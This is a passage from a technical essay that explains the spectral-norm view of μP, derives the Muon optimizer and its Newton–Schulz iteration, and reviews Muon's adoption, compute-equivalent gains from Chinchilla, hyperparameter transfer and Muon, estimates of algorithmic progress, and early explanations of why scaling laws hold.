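The weights between two layers form a matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any input vector. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, showed that μP is equivalent to one condition on every layer of a network:

spectral norm of the weights ∝ √(outputs ÷ inputs)

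spectral norm of each update ∝ √(outputs ÷ inputs)

The reason is mostly geometric. A list of n signals, each of typical size 1, forms a vector of length about √n. To turn inputs of size 1 into outputs of size 1, the weights must multiply the vector's length by √(outputs ÷ inputs). Updates must follow the same scaling for one training step to change the signals by a similar proportion at every width.

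The spectral norm is the most a matrix can stretch any vector, so the argument also requires that real signals get stretched by about that much. Yang and colleagues show that they do. A random matrix with at least as many outputs as inputs stretches a typical vector by an amount close to its maximum. The update from a single training example is the outer product of two vectors, one of which is the layer's input, so the update stretches that input by the maximum amount.

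The condition reproduces the μP rules for Adam. Suppose the random initial weights have typical size σ and Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate η.

| Layer | Spectral norm required | Norm of the initial weights | Norm of an Adam update | Resulting rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden (n inputs, n outputs) | constant | ∝ σ√n | ∝ ηn | σ ∝ 1/√n, η ∝ 1/n |
| Output (n inputs, fixed outputs) | ∝ 1/√n | ∝ σ√n | ∝ η√n | σ ∝ 1/n, η ∝ 1/n |
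| Embedding (n outputs) | ∝ √n | ∝ σ√n | ∝ η√n | σ and η constant |

(The embedding is a special case because a token selects a single column of the matrix, so the input vector has length 1 at any vocabulary size.)

Yang and Hu's original derivation had to follow the distribution of every signal in the infinite-width limit. The new derivation needs only elementary linear algebra, and its condition is the same for every optimizer. Its main proofs cover simple fully connected networks and the plain optimizer, and it describes only how settings change with width.

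It also shows why some older ways of sizing updates go wrong. Several optimizers control the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 64 has a spectral norm of about 2, because its stretching is spread over all directions. An update with the same Frobenius norm that acts in only one direction has a spectral norm of 64.

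### Deriving Muon

If the spectral norm is the right measure of an update's size, a developer can ask which update of a given spectral norm reduces the loss most. Any matrix can be written as a sum of pieces, each of which takes one input direction v to one output direction u and stretches it by a factor s, called a singular value. The largest singular value is the spectral norm. For the gradient matrix G,

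G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Subtracting a small update η × O from the weights changes the loss by approximately

reduction in loss ≈ η × (s₁ × u₁ᵀOv₁ + s₂ × u₂ᵀOv₂ + …)

Each term uᵀOv measures how far O moves an input in direction v towards direction u. If O has a spectral norm of at most 1, none of these terms can exceed 1. The best update makes them all equal to 1:

O = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is the gradient matrix with all its singular values set to one, called its orthogonal (or polar) factor. Muon applies the operation to momentum, a running total of recent gradients that smooths out noise. If the limit is on the change in each weight instead of on the spectral norm, the same argument gives a step of plus or minus η for every weight, which is roughly Adam.

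The difference can be large. In a hypothetical layer, the gradient has one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1. The plain gradient, scaled down to a spectral norm of 1, gives a predicted loss reduction of 110η, while Muon's update gives 1,009η, about nine times as much. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) found a similar imbalance in real momentum matrices, where one singular value was often at least ten times larger than the rest. However, the formula assumes very small steps and ignores curvature, the way the slope of the loss changes along the step, so it doesn't predict how much faster a real run will be.

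### Newton–Schulz iteration

Computing singular values exactly is too slow to do at every training step. Muon approximates the answer by Newton–Schulz iteration, which uses only matrix multiplications, the operation that AI chips do best. It first divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats a step such as

new X = 2X − 1.5 × XXᵀX + 0.5 × XXᵀXXᵀX

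The products with XXᵀ leave the directions u and v alone and raise the singular values to the third and fifth powers. Each singular value x therefore becomes

2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

A value of 1 stays at 1, and a very small value roughly doubles. The table tracks a 2 × 2 matrix whose Frobenius norm is already 1.

| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row | Singular values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.620, 0.340 | 0.340, 0.620 | 0.960, 0.280 |
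| XXᵀX | 0.453, 0.431 | 0.431, 0.453 | 0.885, 0.022 |
| XXᵀXXᵀX | 0.409, 0.407 | 0.407, 0.409 | 0.815, 0.002 |
| After one step | 0.764, 0.236 | 0.236, 0.764 | 1.001, 0.528 |
| After two steps | 0.928, 0.072 | 0.072, 0.928 | 1.000, 0.856 |
| After three steps | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.001 |

For instance, the top-left entry after one step is 2 × 0.620 − 1.5 × 0.453 + 0.5 × 0.409 ≈ 0.764. The exact answer for this matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so three steps are enough.

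After five steps of this formula, any singular value that started below about 0.003 is still under 0.1, so Muon nearly ignores those directions. Magakyan and colleagues found that the singular values of momentum shrink as models grow. In most layers they fell roughly as model size to the power −0.25, but in some late layers the exponent reached −0.96. In a model 100 times larger, they would be about 3 times smaller in most layers and 83 times smaller in the worst ones. However, updates that kept only the top half of the directions performed nearly as well as full Muon. Keeping the top quarter made training 10 to 20% less efficient in tokens, and keeping the top tenth made it about 50% less efficient.

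Common implementations use coefficients that amplify small values faster. The version in Muon's original release multiplies them by about 3.4 per step instead of 2, so five steps amplify them nearly 500 times instead of 32. This leaves the singular values anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.3, but in experiments that did not hurt the loss.

### From speed contests to DeepSeek-V4

Muon first proved effective in NanoGPT speedrunning, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. In October 2024, Keller Jordan's switch from AdamW to Muon improved the training speed by 35%. The next 12 records, set by seven researchers, all used Muon. Jordan argued that this was better evidence than an ordinary comparison, because researchers often fail to tune the AdamW runs they compare new optimizers with. Each step of Muon takes longer than a step of AdamW, so if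 better-tuned AdamW could learn as much from the same text, anyone could set a new record by switching back to AdamW.

The contest provided little evidence about large models. When Jordan and others described Muon that December, they did not know whether it would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters or run efficiently across thousands of chips.

In February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported results from Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. According to the summary in *MuonAll* (2025), its researchers trained the model on 5.7 trillion tokens after adding AdamW's weight decay to Muon and adjusting the size of the updates. They reported that Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that this figure comes from compute-optimal training.

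How much compute Muon's extra matrix multiplications add depends on the software. For a training run like the one for Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model, the theoretical overhead is about 0.5% of the compute. *Dion* (2025) points out that this figure assumes no repeated work, whereas the distributed version of Muon then available repeated the same calculations on many chips. Muon does need less memory than Adam, because it stores one running total per weight instead of two.

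Moonshot later trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with Muon. DeepSeek used Muon for most parts of its V4 models because, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it converges faster and makes training more stable. DeepSeek kept AdamW for the embedding, the output layer and a few small components, and used ten Newton–Schulz steps instead of the usual five. In July 2026 Apte found that published recipes for large open mixture-of-experts models had largely converged on Muon for the weight matrices, usually with the same weight decay and schedule for lowering the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab used Muon for its model Inkling, and Microsoft used it for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Other closed developers rarely disclose their optimizers, so it is hard to know how common Muon is among them.

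Part of Muon's appeal may be that it works well with large batches. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Nvidia trained models of up to 72 billion parameters with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Once batches passed the critical size, AdamW learned less per token, while Muon and SOAP kept their efficiency. SOAP is a more elaborate optimizer that applies Adam after rotating each gradient to line up with patterns in earlier ones. An improved version of it did slightly better than Muon but needs much more memory. Larger batches shorten a run, so staying efficient at large batch sizes can matter even when the saving in tokens is modest.

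### How much of it came from theory

Muon's central operation came from theory. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024), Jeremy Bernstein, who had co-written the spectral condition paper, and Laker Newhouse showed that if Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, stops averaging over past gradients, its update is the best one under a spectral-norm limit. An appendix recommended computing this update with Newton–Schulz iteration. Bernstein had been discussing the idea online for months before they sent the paper to Jordan. Bernstein and Newhouse later wrote in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* that their methods "were used in the Muon optimizer".

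Muon's central operation, setting singular values to one, had also appeared earlier but was not widely adopted. Separate groups applied it to gradients in 2015 and 2022. The 2022 method performed worse than a well-tuned standard optimizer, perhaps because it applied momentum after the operation instead of before it. Muon's designers used experiments to decide to apply momentum first and to settle several other details.

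| Feature of Muon | Main source |
| --- | --- |
| All singular values of the update set to one | Theory, with earlier precedents |
| Newton–Schulz iteration | Theory paper's appendix |
| Momentum before the iteration | Experiment |
| Tolerance for inexact singular values | Experiment |
| Separate updates for query, key and value weights | Experiment |
| AdamW for the embedding | Theory and experiment |
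| AdamW for the output layer | Experiment |
| Update size in Moonshot's version | Matching AdamW's updates |

The last row fits the theory least well. An n × n matrix whose singular values are all one has entries of typical size 1/√n, which become tiny in wide layers. Zhao (2026), in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*, recounts that the original Muon did poorly at scale because its updates didn't match the size of AdamW's updates to other parts of the model. Moonshot multiplied Muon's updates by 0.2√n, which makes the typical entry 0.2 and lets a developer reuse AdamW's learning rate. But this also makes the spectral norm 0.2√n, while the spectral condition requires it to stay constant in a square layer. At a fixed learning rate, making the model four times wider doubles the spectral norm of every update. DeepSeek also rescaled its updates so that it could reuse AdamW's settings. PyTorch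 now offers Jordan's, Moonshot's and Bernstein's scalings as separate options and uses Jordan's by default.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Allocation*, think the spectral-norm argument explains Muon's stable training and learning-rate transfer but not its speed, because the argument ignores curvature. They took model checkpoints from partway through training, split the momentum into its singular directions, and measured which step size along each direction most reduced the loss on text that had not produced the gradient. The top direction allowed steps only about as large as the learning rate already in use, while most of the others allowed steps several times larger. Muon gives every direction the same step, which is closer to the measured optimum than AdamW's steps but still far from it.

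They then built a version that leaves the top direction alone and enlarges the others. It needed 13 to 24% fewer tokens than Muon to reach the same loss, in models of 124 million to 1 billion parameters. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) report in *Muon is Not That Special* that updates with random singular values, or with the order of the singular values inverted, work just as well as Muon's. Inverting the order gives the largest steps to the directions with the weakest gradients, which roughly fits Wu's measurements. The two results suggest that Muon is fast mainly because it stops a few strong directions from dominating each update. Setting all the singular values to one takes little compute, but it is probably not the only way to do that, or the best.

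### Estimates against tuned baselines

Most published estimates of Muon's advantage over AdamW are lower than Moonshot's. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from Essential AI, reports a saving of 10 to 15% in tokens. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compares optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and reports that Muon and similar methods give a speed-up of 30 to 40% in training steps over well-tuned AdamW. This is close to the 35% from the speed contest, where competitors also had good reason to tune AdamW. In the *Fantastic Optimizers* comparison, Muon's lead was largest at the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters, and SOAP overtook it at eight times that ratio or more. Many developers train on more text than the Chinchilla ratio calls for, so a gain measured at that ratio may overstate what they get.

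These studies suggest that Moonshot's twofold figure is at the upper end of the range. They don't show that it was wrong, because they used different model sizes, batch sizes and tuning.

Tuning can change such results substantially, as experiments on a modification of Muon show. Apte proposed reducing weight decay in step with the learning rate, so that it fades towards the end of a run. With the same settings for both versions, the modified Muon reached plain Muon's final loss in 22 to 29% fewer steps on models with 30 to 310 million active parameters. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, repeated the comparison on models with 2 to 15 million active parameters. With one shared setting, the modification was as good as giving plain Muon 1.52 times the compute. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each version, the gain at the smallest size fell to 1.03 times,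 and about 90% of the improvement in loss had come from a badly tuned baseline.

The share of the gain that remained after tuning grew from about 10% to 21% as the models got eight times larger. Xin's largest model was smaller than Apte's smallest, so the modification may still be useful at scale. The experiment shows how easily a shared setting can exaggerate the benefit of a new optimizer. Both versions were forms of Muon, though, so it doesn't show that 90% of Muon's lead over AdamW would disappear.

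### After fine-tuning

A lower pre-training loss matters to users only if the advantage remains after post-training. Li, Gai and colleagues tested whether it does in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026). They pre-trained nearly 600 models of 30 to 600 million parameters with either Muon or AdamW, and did about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on four datasets. After each run they measured how well the model had learned the new task and how much its loss on ordinary text had risen, which indicates forgetting.

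Muon always gave a lower pre-training loss than AdamW. With little pre-training text, it also gave a better balance of learning and forgetting, but AdamW overtook it with enough text. On a set of mathematics questions, this happened at 320 tokens per parameter for a 30-million-parameter model and at 10 for a 600-million-parameter model. At larger model sizes, Muon's lead in pre-training loss was smaller and its models forgot more.

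If that trend continued to frontier scale, AdamW would do better than Muon for nearly any realistic amount of text. That would be a long extrapolation, since Kimi K2 has over 1,600 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. Fine-tuning on four datasets is also very different from the long reinforcement learning that developers now use. Moonshot had reported that Muon matched AdamW in fine-tuning, but it tested Muon as the optimizer for fine-tuning an existing model, which doesn't show how well models pre-trained with Muon adapt.

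Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is how far the right token's score is above the wrong tokens' scores, relative to the spread of the wrong scores. A model is easier to disturb when this margin is small. By this measure, models trained with Muon were harder to disturb at small data budgets, and models trained with AdamW were harder to disturb at large ones. Li and colleagues also proved a similar result for one update of a much simpler system that stores pairs of vectors, though with plain gradient descent in place of AdamW.

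### Imperfect transfer

Because Muon fixes the spectral norm of every update, the same learning rate should in theory work at every width. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, tell users they shouldn't need to retune the optimizer as a model grows. Essential AI combined Muon with μP and transferred learning rates to models with up to 3.7 billion parameters, but included a procedure to catch the errors that μP leaves.

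*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that the best learning rate still drifted noticeably across models of 70 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The paper describes Muon as only "half-aligned" with μP, because the spectral condition covers both the updates and the weights, but Muon controls only the updates. The weights can grow or shrink over a long run, which changes the relative effect of an update of fixed size.

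*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* explains that Muon with weight decay implicitly caps the spectral norm of the weights, but the cap can be very loose. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction η × λ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. In Moonshot's version, each step also adds at most η × 0.2√n to the norm, where n is the width, so the norm can't settle above 0.2√n ÷ λ. With a width of 4,096 and the usual λ of 0.1, the cap is 128, while the norm is about 2 when training starts.

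Xie and colleagues instead rescale the weights at every step to keep their spectral norm fixed, and adjust each update to respect that limit. In their tests this removed most of the drift and gave a lower loss than Muon. Zhao argues that it is enough to keep each update away from the direction the weights already stretch most, at least up to a width of about 4,096. Both proposals enforce the half of the 2023 condition that Muon leaves out. Developers of large models have relied more on fixes for specific problems. Moonshot saw attention scores blow up during training with Muon, and DeepSeek avoided the problem by normalizing queries and keys.

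### Motives

The researchers behind this work wanted to understand wide networks and to train models faster and more cheaply. They did not state safety as an aim. Yang and colleagues hoped to explain clearly how feature learning scales. Jordan complained that weak baselines waste the time and money of small laboratories, while companies spending billions on training would gladly adopt an optimizer that worked. Muon is therefore an example of research on how networks learn becoming a training method, but without the safety motive that complicates the history of scaling laws.

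The term "feature learning" can make the work seem closer to interpretability than it is. Yang and colleagues use it to mean only that a layer's signals change substantially during training. In a footnote, they distinguish this from learning features that people can interpret, and argue that the first is necessary for the second.

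## How much compute each advance was worth

Chinchilla's rule for dividing a compute budget, μP's rules for learning rates and Muon's update all lower a model's loss, but in such different ways that comparing them requires a common unit. Researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the extra compute that would have achieved the same improvement. The gain is simple to calculate, but deciding what developers would otherwise have done is harder, and that choice can change the result severalfold.

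### Matching the loss and comparing the compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation in four steps. Train a model with compute C by the old method and measure its performance. Train another with the same compute and the improvement. Estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to match the better result. Then

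gain = C′ ÷ C

The old method has to be at its best in both cases, because a badly planned baseline flatters whatever replaces it.

Davidson and colleagues used published results on techniques that developers apply after pre-training, and could often find only a lower limit on the gain. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20, from extra training that used about 0.1% as much compute as the original run. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, the gain was over 3,900 at following instructions, but there was no gain on many standard language tests. A gain therefore applies only to one measure of performance, which for pre-training methods is usually loss.

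Another way to measure the gain is to find how little compute the new method needs to match the old result. The two measurements agree only if the gain is the same at every scale.

### The Chinchilla gain, recalculated

Working backwards from DeepMind's Gopher gives a value for the 2022 rule. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give

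size penalty = 406.4 ÷ (280 billion)^0.34 ≈ 0.052

text penalty = 410.7 ÷ (300 billion)^0.28 ≈ 0.251

The loss above the floor is the sum, 0.303. At the cheapest split, α times the size penalty equals β times the text penalty, so the size penalty should be β ÷ (α + β), or 45%, of the total. That makes it 0.137 and the text penalty 0.166. Solving each for the quantity underneath gives

N = (406.4 ÷ 0.137)^(1 ÷ 0.34) ≈ 16 billion parameters

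D = (410.7 ÷ 0.166)^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 1.3 trillion tokens

Training that model takes 6 × N × D ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations, about a quarter of Gopher's 5.0 × 10²³. The table repeats the calculation with the two other sets of constants that Besiroglu and colleagues give.

| Constants | Gopher's loss above the floor | Cheapest model with the same loss | Its training tokens | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
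| As printed in 2022 | 0.303 | 16 billion | 1.3 trillion | 3.9 |
| Same fit before rounding | 0.274 | 23 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3.1 |
| Corrected fit of 2024 | 0.182 | 47 billion | 0.9 trillion | 2.0 |

Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 accounts for nearly half of the difference between 3.9 and 2.0. The corrected constants are uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B, the constant in the text penalty, at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. The usual fitting procedure starts an optimizer from a grid of initial guesses for all five constants, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the limits and spacing of that grid "entirely heuristic". I would trust "about two" more than "about four" because the corrected fit agrees with DeepMind's other two methods, but the second digit is not meaningful.

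Davidson's forward definition can give a different answer, because it depends on a guess about how developers would have scaled up the old method. If they had kept Gopher's ratio of text to parameters, the gain is still 2.0 with the corrected constants. But they had been enlarging the model while keeping the text at about 300 billion tokens. On that path, matching the best model for Gopher's budget would have taken 1.4 trillion parameters and 4.9 times the compute. With the printed constants, the gain is infinite because no model would have been large enough. The text penalty alone (0.251) exceeds the best model's entire loss above the floor (0.246).

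The same formula gives a rough value for Kaplan's 2020 rule. If OpenAI had kept to the older habit and spent GPT-3's budget in the proportions of RoBERTa-Large, about 5,600 tokens per parameter, it would have trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. Such a model would have needed about 7 times the compute to match GPT-3 by the corrected constants, but only 1.2 times by the printed ones. The correction halves Chinchilla's gain but raises Kaplan's, because it makes very large amounts of text less useful. Neither figure is reliable, because the ratio lies far outside DeepMind's data and OpenAI would have had to repeat its largest text collection about 40 times. Still, Kaplan's rule, which came from a safety-motivated group, may have been worth as much as the Chinchilla rule that corrected it.

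### What hyperparameter transfer saves

Hyperparameter transfer changes how much compute it takes to find good settings, so the calculation has to include both the search and the final run. In the test on the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, the search used 7% as much compute as the final run, for a total of 1.07 times that run's compute. The gain depends on what OpenAI would have done without transfer.

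One possible comparison is with the same search at full size. The 467 trials would then have used as much compute as 10.9 final runs, making transfer worth a factor of 11. No developer would have run that search, so the figure is of little use.

A more realistic alternative is to guess the settings or reuse old ones. The tuned model did about as well as the published GPT-3 version with 13 billion parameters, which had used 1.9 times as much compute. Counting the compute used in the search, the gain is a factor of 1.8. The measured losses, 1.98 for the tuned model and 2.03 for the baseline, imply a smaller gain. Under Kaplan's law for compute, that 2.5% difference is worth a factor of about 1.6, or 1.5 after counting the search. Both estimates are probably too high, because μP was not the only change from the baseline.

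Guessing can also ruin a run. If there is a one-in-five chance of a failure that wastes half the compute, the expected loss is 10% of a run, slightly more than the search uses. The search takes a smaller share of the compute as the target model grows, because the small model can stay small. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the same search would have used only 0.25% of the compute, assuming that the settings it found were still good at that size.

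The third alternative is to measure the best learning rate on small models and extrapolate, without a theory of how it should change with width. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for their own experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At each of 11 widths they tried eight learning rates, using 5% of the full token budget per trial. They fitted a parabola to the final losses, took its lowest point as the best rate, and fitted a power law to the best rates across model sizes.

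Eight trials, each 5% as long as a full run, use 40% of the compute of a full run at that model size. If the largest model in the sweep is a tenth of the final model's size and a full run trains it on a tenth of the text, that run takes a hundredth of the final compute. The sweep at that size therefore takes 0.4%, and the smaller sizes add little. This is less compute than the 7% search for GPT-3, though it tunes only one setting. The learning rate it finds must also be corrected for run length, because by the Apple team's rule the best rate for a run one-twentieth as long is about 4.5 times higher.

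Extrapolation also wastes some compute, which Xin measured for the product of learning rate and weight decay. A rule fitted to models of 2 and 4 million active parameters overshot the best value at 15 million by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. The error raised the loss by 0.0014 to 0.0020 bits per byte, equivalent to wasting roughly 2% of the compute if the conversion Xin used at the smallest size still holds.

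Compared with fitting the rates, theory improved compute efficiency by a factor close to 1, which is almost no gain. The factor may be below 1 for some models, since the Shanghai group's fitted rates did better than transferred ones. Transfer helped most when developers would otherwise have guessed, and probably fewer of them did so each year as fitting became routine.

### Muon, and all three against the total

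Moonshot claims that Muon is twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, which would make its gain equal to the corrected Chinchilla gain. But estimates against well-tuned baselines put Muon's gain at only 1.1 to 1.4 times.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated overall progress using published results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few sets of text. They fitted a formula like Chinchilla's in which a given number of parameters or tokens counts for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold.

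The last column of the table converts each gain into time at that rate.

| Advance | Compared with | Gain | Months of average progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla split | Gopher, corrected constants | 2.0 | 8 |
| Chinchilla split | Gopher, printed constants | 3.9 | 17 |
| Hyperparameter transfer | OpenAI's 2020 settings | 1.5 to 1.8 | 5 to 7 |
| Hyperparameter transfer | Learning rates fitted on small runs | about 1 | 0 |
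| Muon | Well-tuned AdamW | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1 to 4 |
| Muon | AdamW, in Moonshot's tests | 2 | 8 |

If the three gains multiplied, the total would be a factor of 2.2 to 14, equivalent to 10 to 32 months of average progress. Without them, developers who increase training compute fivefold a year would have reached the same loss 6 to 20 months later. That is a substantial contribution from a few lines of research, but far less than 22,000.

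### Newer estimates of the total

Estimates made since 2024 disagree about the speed of progress, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised 2026 | Loss, extrapolated from small experiments, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
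| Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | A combined score from 38 benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | Later models catching up with earlier ones, 2023 to 2025, including post-training | 16- to 60-fold |

The benchmark estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which placed 179 models on one scale of ability and assumed that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. It took the slope from three generations of Meta's Llama models and credited better methods with any improvement that compute did not explain. The range is wide because the Llama 2 slope implies a fourfold gain a year and the Llama 3.1 slope a twentyfold gain.

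The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which follows the models that were most efficient for their ability at each date. This estimate includes post-training, so it can't be compared directly with the loss estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei of about fourfold a year and a separate study by Gundlach that used the falling prices of open models to estimate about threefold.

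### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs (the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017), saved only a factor of 7.9.

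They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's loss above the floor fell as compute to the power −0.093, and the LSTM's as compute to the power −0.067. At the compute levels of 2017, the LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute to match the Transformer's loss. Because the slopes differ, that multiple grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

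Extended to a typical notable model of 2023, which used 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of the total gain is about 3,360-fold. This is roughly the product of a factor of 352 from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 from the move from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's, and 2.6 from everything that does not depend on scale. For a small developer using 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain over the same years may have been only about 20-fold.

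The Chinchilla figure here also depends on the constants published in 2022. With the corrected constants, the same calculation gives 2.4. In either case the figure grows with compute, because Kaplan's rule is further from the best split at larger budgets.

When the gain from an advance grows with compute, the advance has two correct compute-equivalent gains at a given budget, depending on which model is trained with that budget. By the fitted lines, an LSTM would need about 3,600 times the compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, while a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with that many operations using about 360 times less compute.

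The largest Transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the total is extrapolated to a 2023 budget more than 10,000 times what they used. Changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% moves the total from 485 to about 36,000. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that LSTMs might scale better with more tuning, which nobody has had much reason to attempt. I find the qualitative result more convincing than the total. It fits a weakness that Ho and colleagues had already admitted in their own figure, which is that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000.

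If this is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of ideas was a few ideas becoming more valuable as compute budgets grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether progress in methods would have looked slower if data centres had not expanded. The evidence from LSTMs suggests it would have. If so, scaling laws contributed in two ways. They improved the split of compute between model size and training data, and they convinced developers to train models large enough to benefit from Transformers. A compute-equivalent gain counts only the improved split.

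Better data may explain much of the rest. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, compares changes to models between GPT-2 and the open model OLMo-2 with changes in public training text. That text went from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit to far larger collections filtered by trained classifiers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may be better data, but warns that relaxing some assumptions could change estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

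### Why the gains don't multiply

Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can overstate their combined effect. In ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the improvements together delivered 7.9×, a third less on a logarithmic scale. Two improvements may fix the same problem, as QK-norm and μP do when either would stabilize the network.

In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University list the savings in training their low-cost model from cheaper chips, low-precision arithmetic, a variant of Muon and a better ordering of the text. They also warn readers not to multiply these savings, because each has its own baseline. Where the curve of score against cost is flat, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in cost. Reordering the text and averaging late versions of the model raised its mean score on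 15 tests from 56.0 to 57.8, and on their curve those 1.8 points correspond to a 2.4-fold difference in cost. They acknowledge that test questions in the later training text may explain part of the gain.

Poorly tuned baselines also inflate published gains, as Xin's test of two versions of Muon showed. Researchers have more reason to tune a new method than the one it replaces, so the average published gain will be too high.

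By contrast, leaving out unpublished methods makes the estimates too low, and closed laboratories keep much of their work on efficiency private. Ho and colleagues could include only models with a known size, dataset and test loss, which excludes most frontier models after 2022. Amodei can see one company's private results and guesses fourfold a year, but he gives only that number and no method.

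## 2021 to 2026: explanations of why scaling laws hold

Most estimates of a compute-equivalent gain rely on a fitted power law, and in 2020 nobody could say why loss should follow one. A good theory could help developers find changes that steepen the power law, which save more compute as the budget grows. The explanations proposed so far disagree mostly about whether the exponent comes from the structure of the data or from the way networks store and process what they learn.

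### The dimension of the data, and noise

Kaplan helped to develop one of the earliest explanations. In 2020 he and Utkarsh Sharma argued that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which examples differ. Suppose a network approximates a smooth function by dividing a d-dimensional space into N patches and fitting a flat piece to each. The width of a patch is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a flat piece grows as the square of that width, and the squared error as the fourth power, so

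squared error ∝ N^(−4/d)

A high dimension therefore means a small exponent, and researchers find small exponents for text. But the dimension is hard to measure independently, and inferring it from the exponent gives inconsistent answers. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, while the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 implies about 11. The estimates differ partly because Kaplan's formula doesn't include a minimum loss.

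Kaplan then joined Yasaman Bahri and others in extending the argument to dataset size. They distinguished it from a second effect, which appears when the network widens while the dataset stays fixed. Part of a network's error comes from its random starting weights. A wide network averages over many units, so this part shrinks as one over the width. This effect applies to models with more capacity than their data can fill, whereas large language models usually have too little capacity for their data.

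### Skills learned in order of use

In 2021 Marcus Hutter proposed a different kind of explanation, in which a learner has many separate features to learn and learns each one the first time it appears in the training data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues extended this idea to model size and tested it on language models in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They call the separate items quanta, each of which might be a fact, a small algorithm or some other basic skill.

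Their model makes three assumptions. A network has either learned a skill or not. It learns the most often used skills first. And the frequency with which text calls on the skill of rank k falls as a power of k:

frequency of skill k ∝ 1 ÷ k^(α+1)

Suppose that predicting each token depends on one skill, and that a token whose skill is missing adds a fixed amount to the loss. After the network has learned the first n skills, the loss above the floor is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others. Adding up that tail lowers the exponent by one:

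loss above the floor ∝ 1 ÷ (n+1)^(α+1) + 1 ÷ (n+2)^(α+1) + … ≈ n^(−α) ÷ α

With α = 0.4 and an endless list of skills, learning the first 10 skills leaves 31% of the removable loss, the first 100 leaves 13%, and the first 1,000 leaves 5%. Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned multiplies the remaining removable loss by about 0.4.

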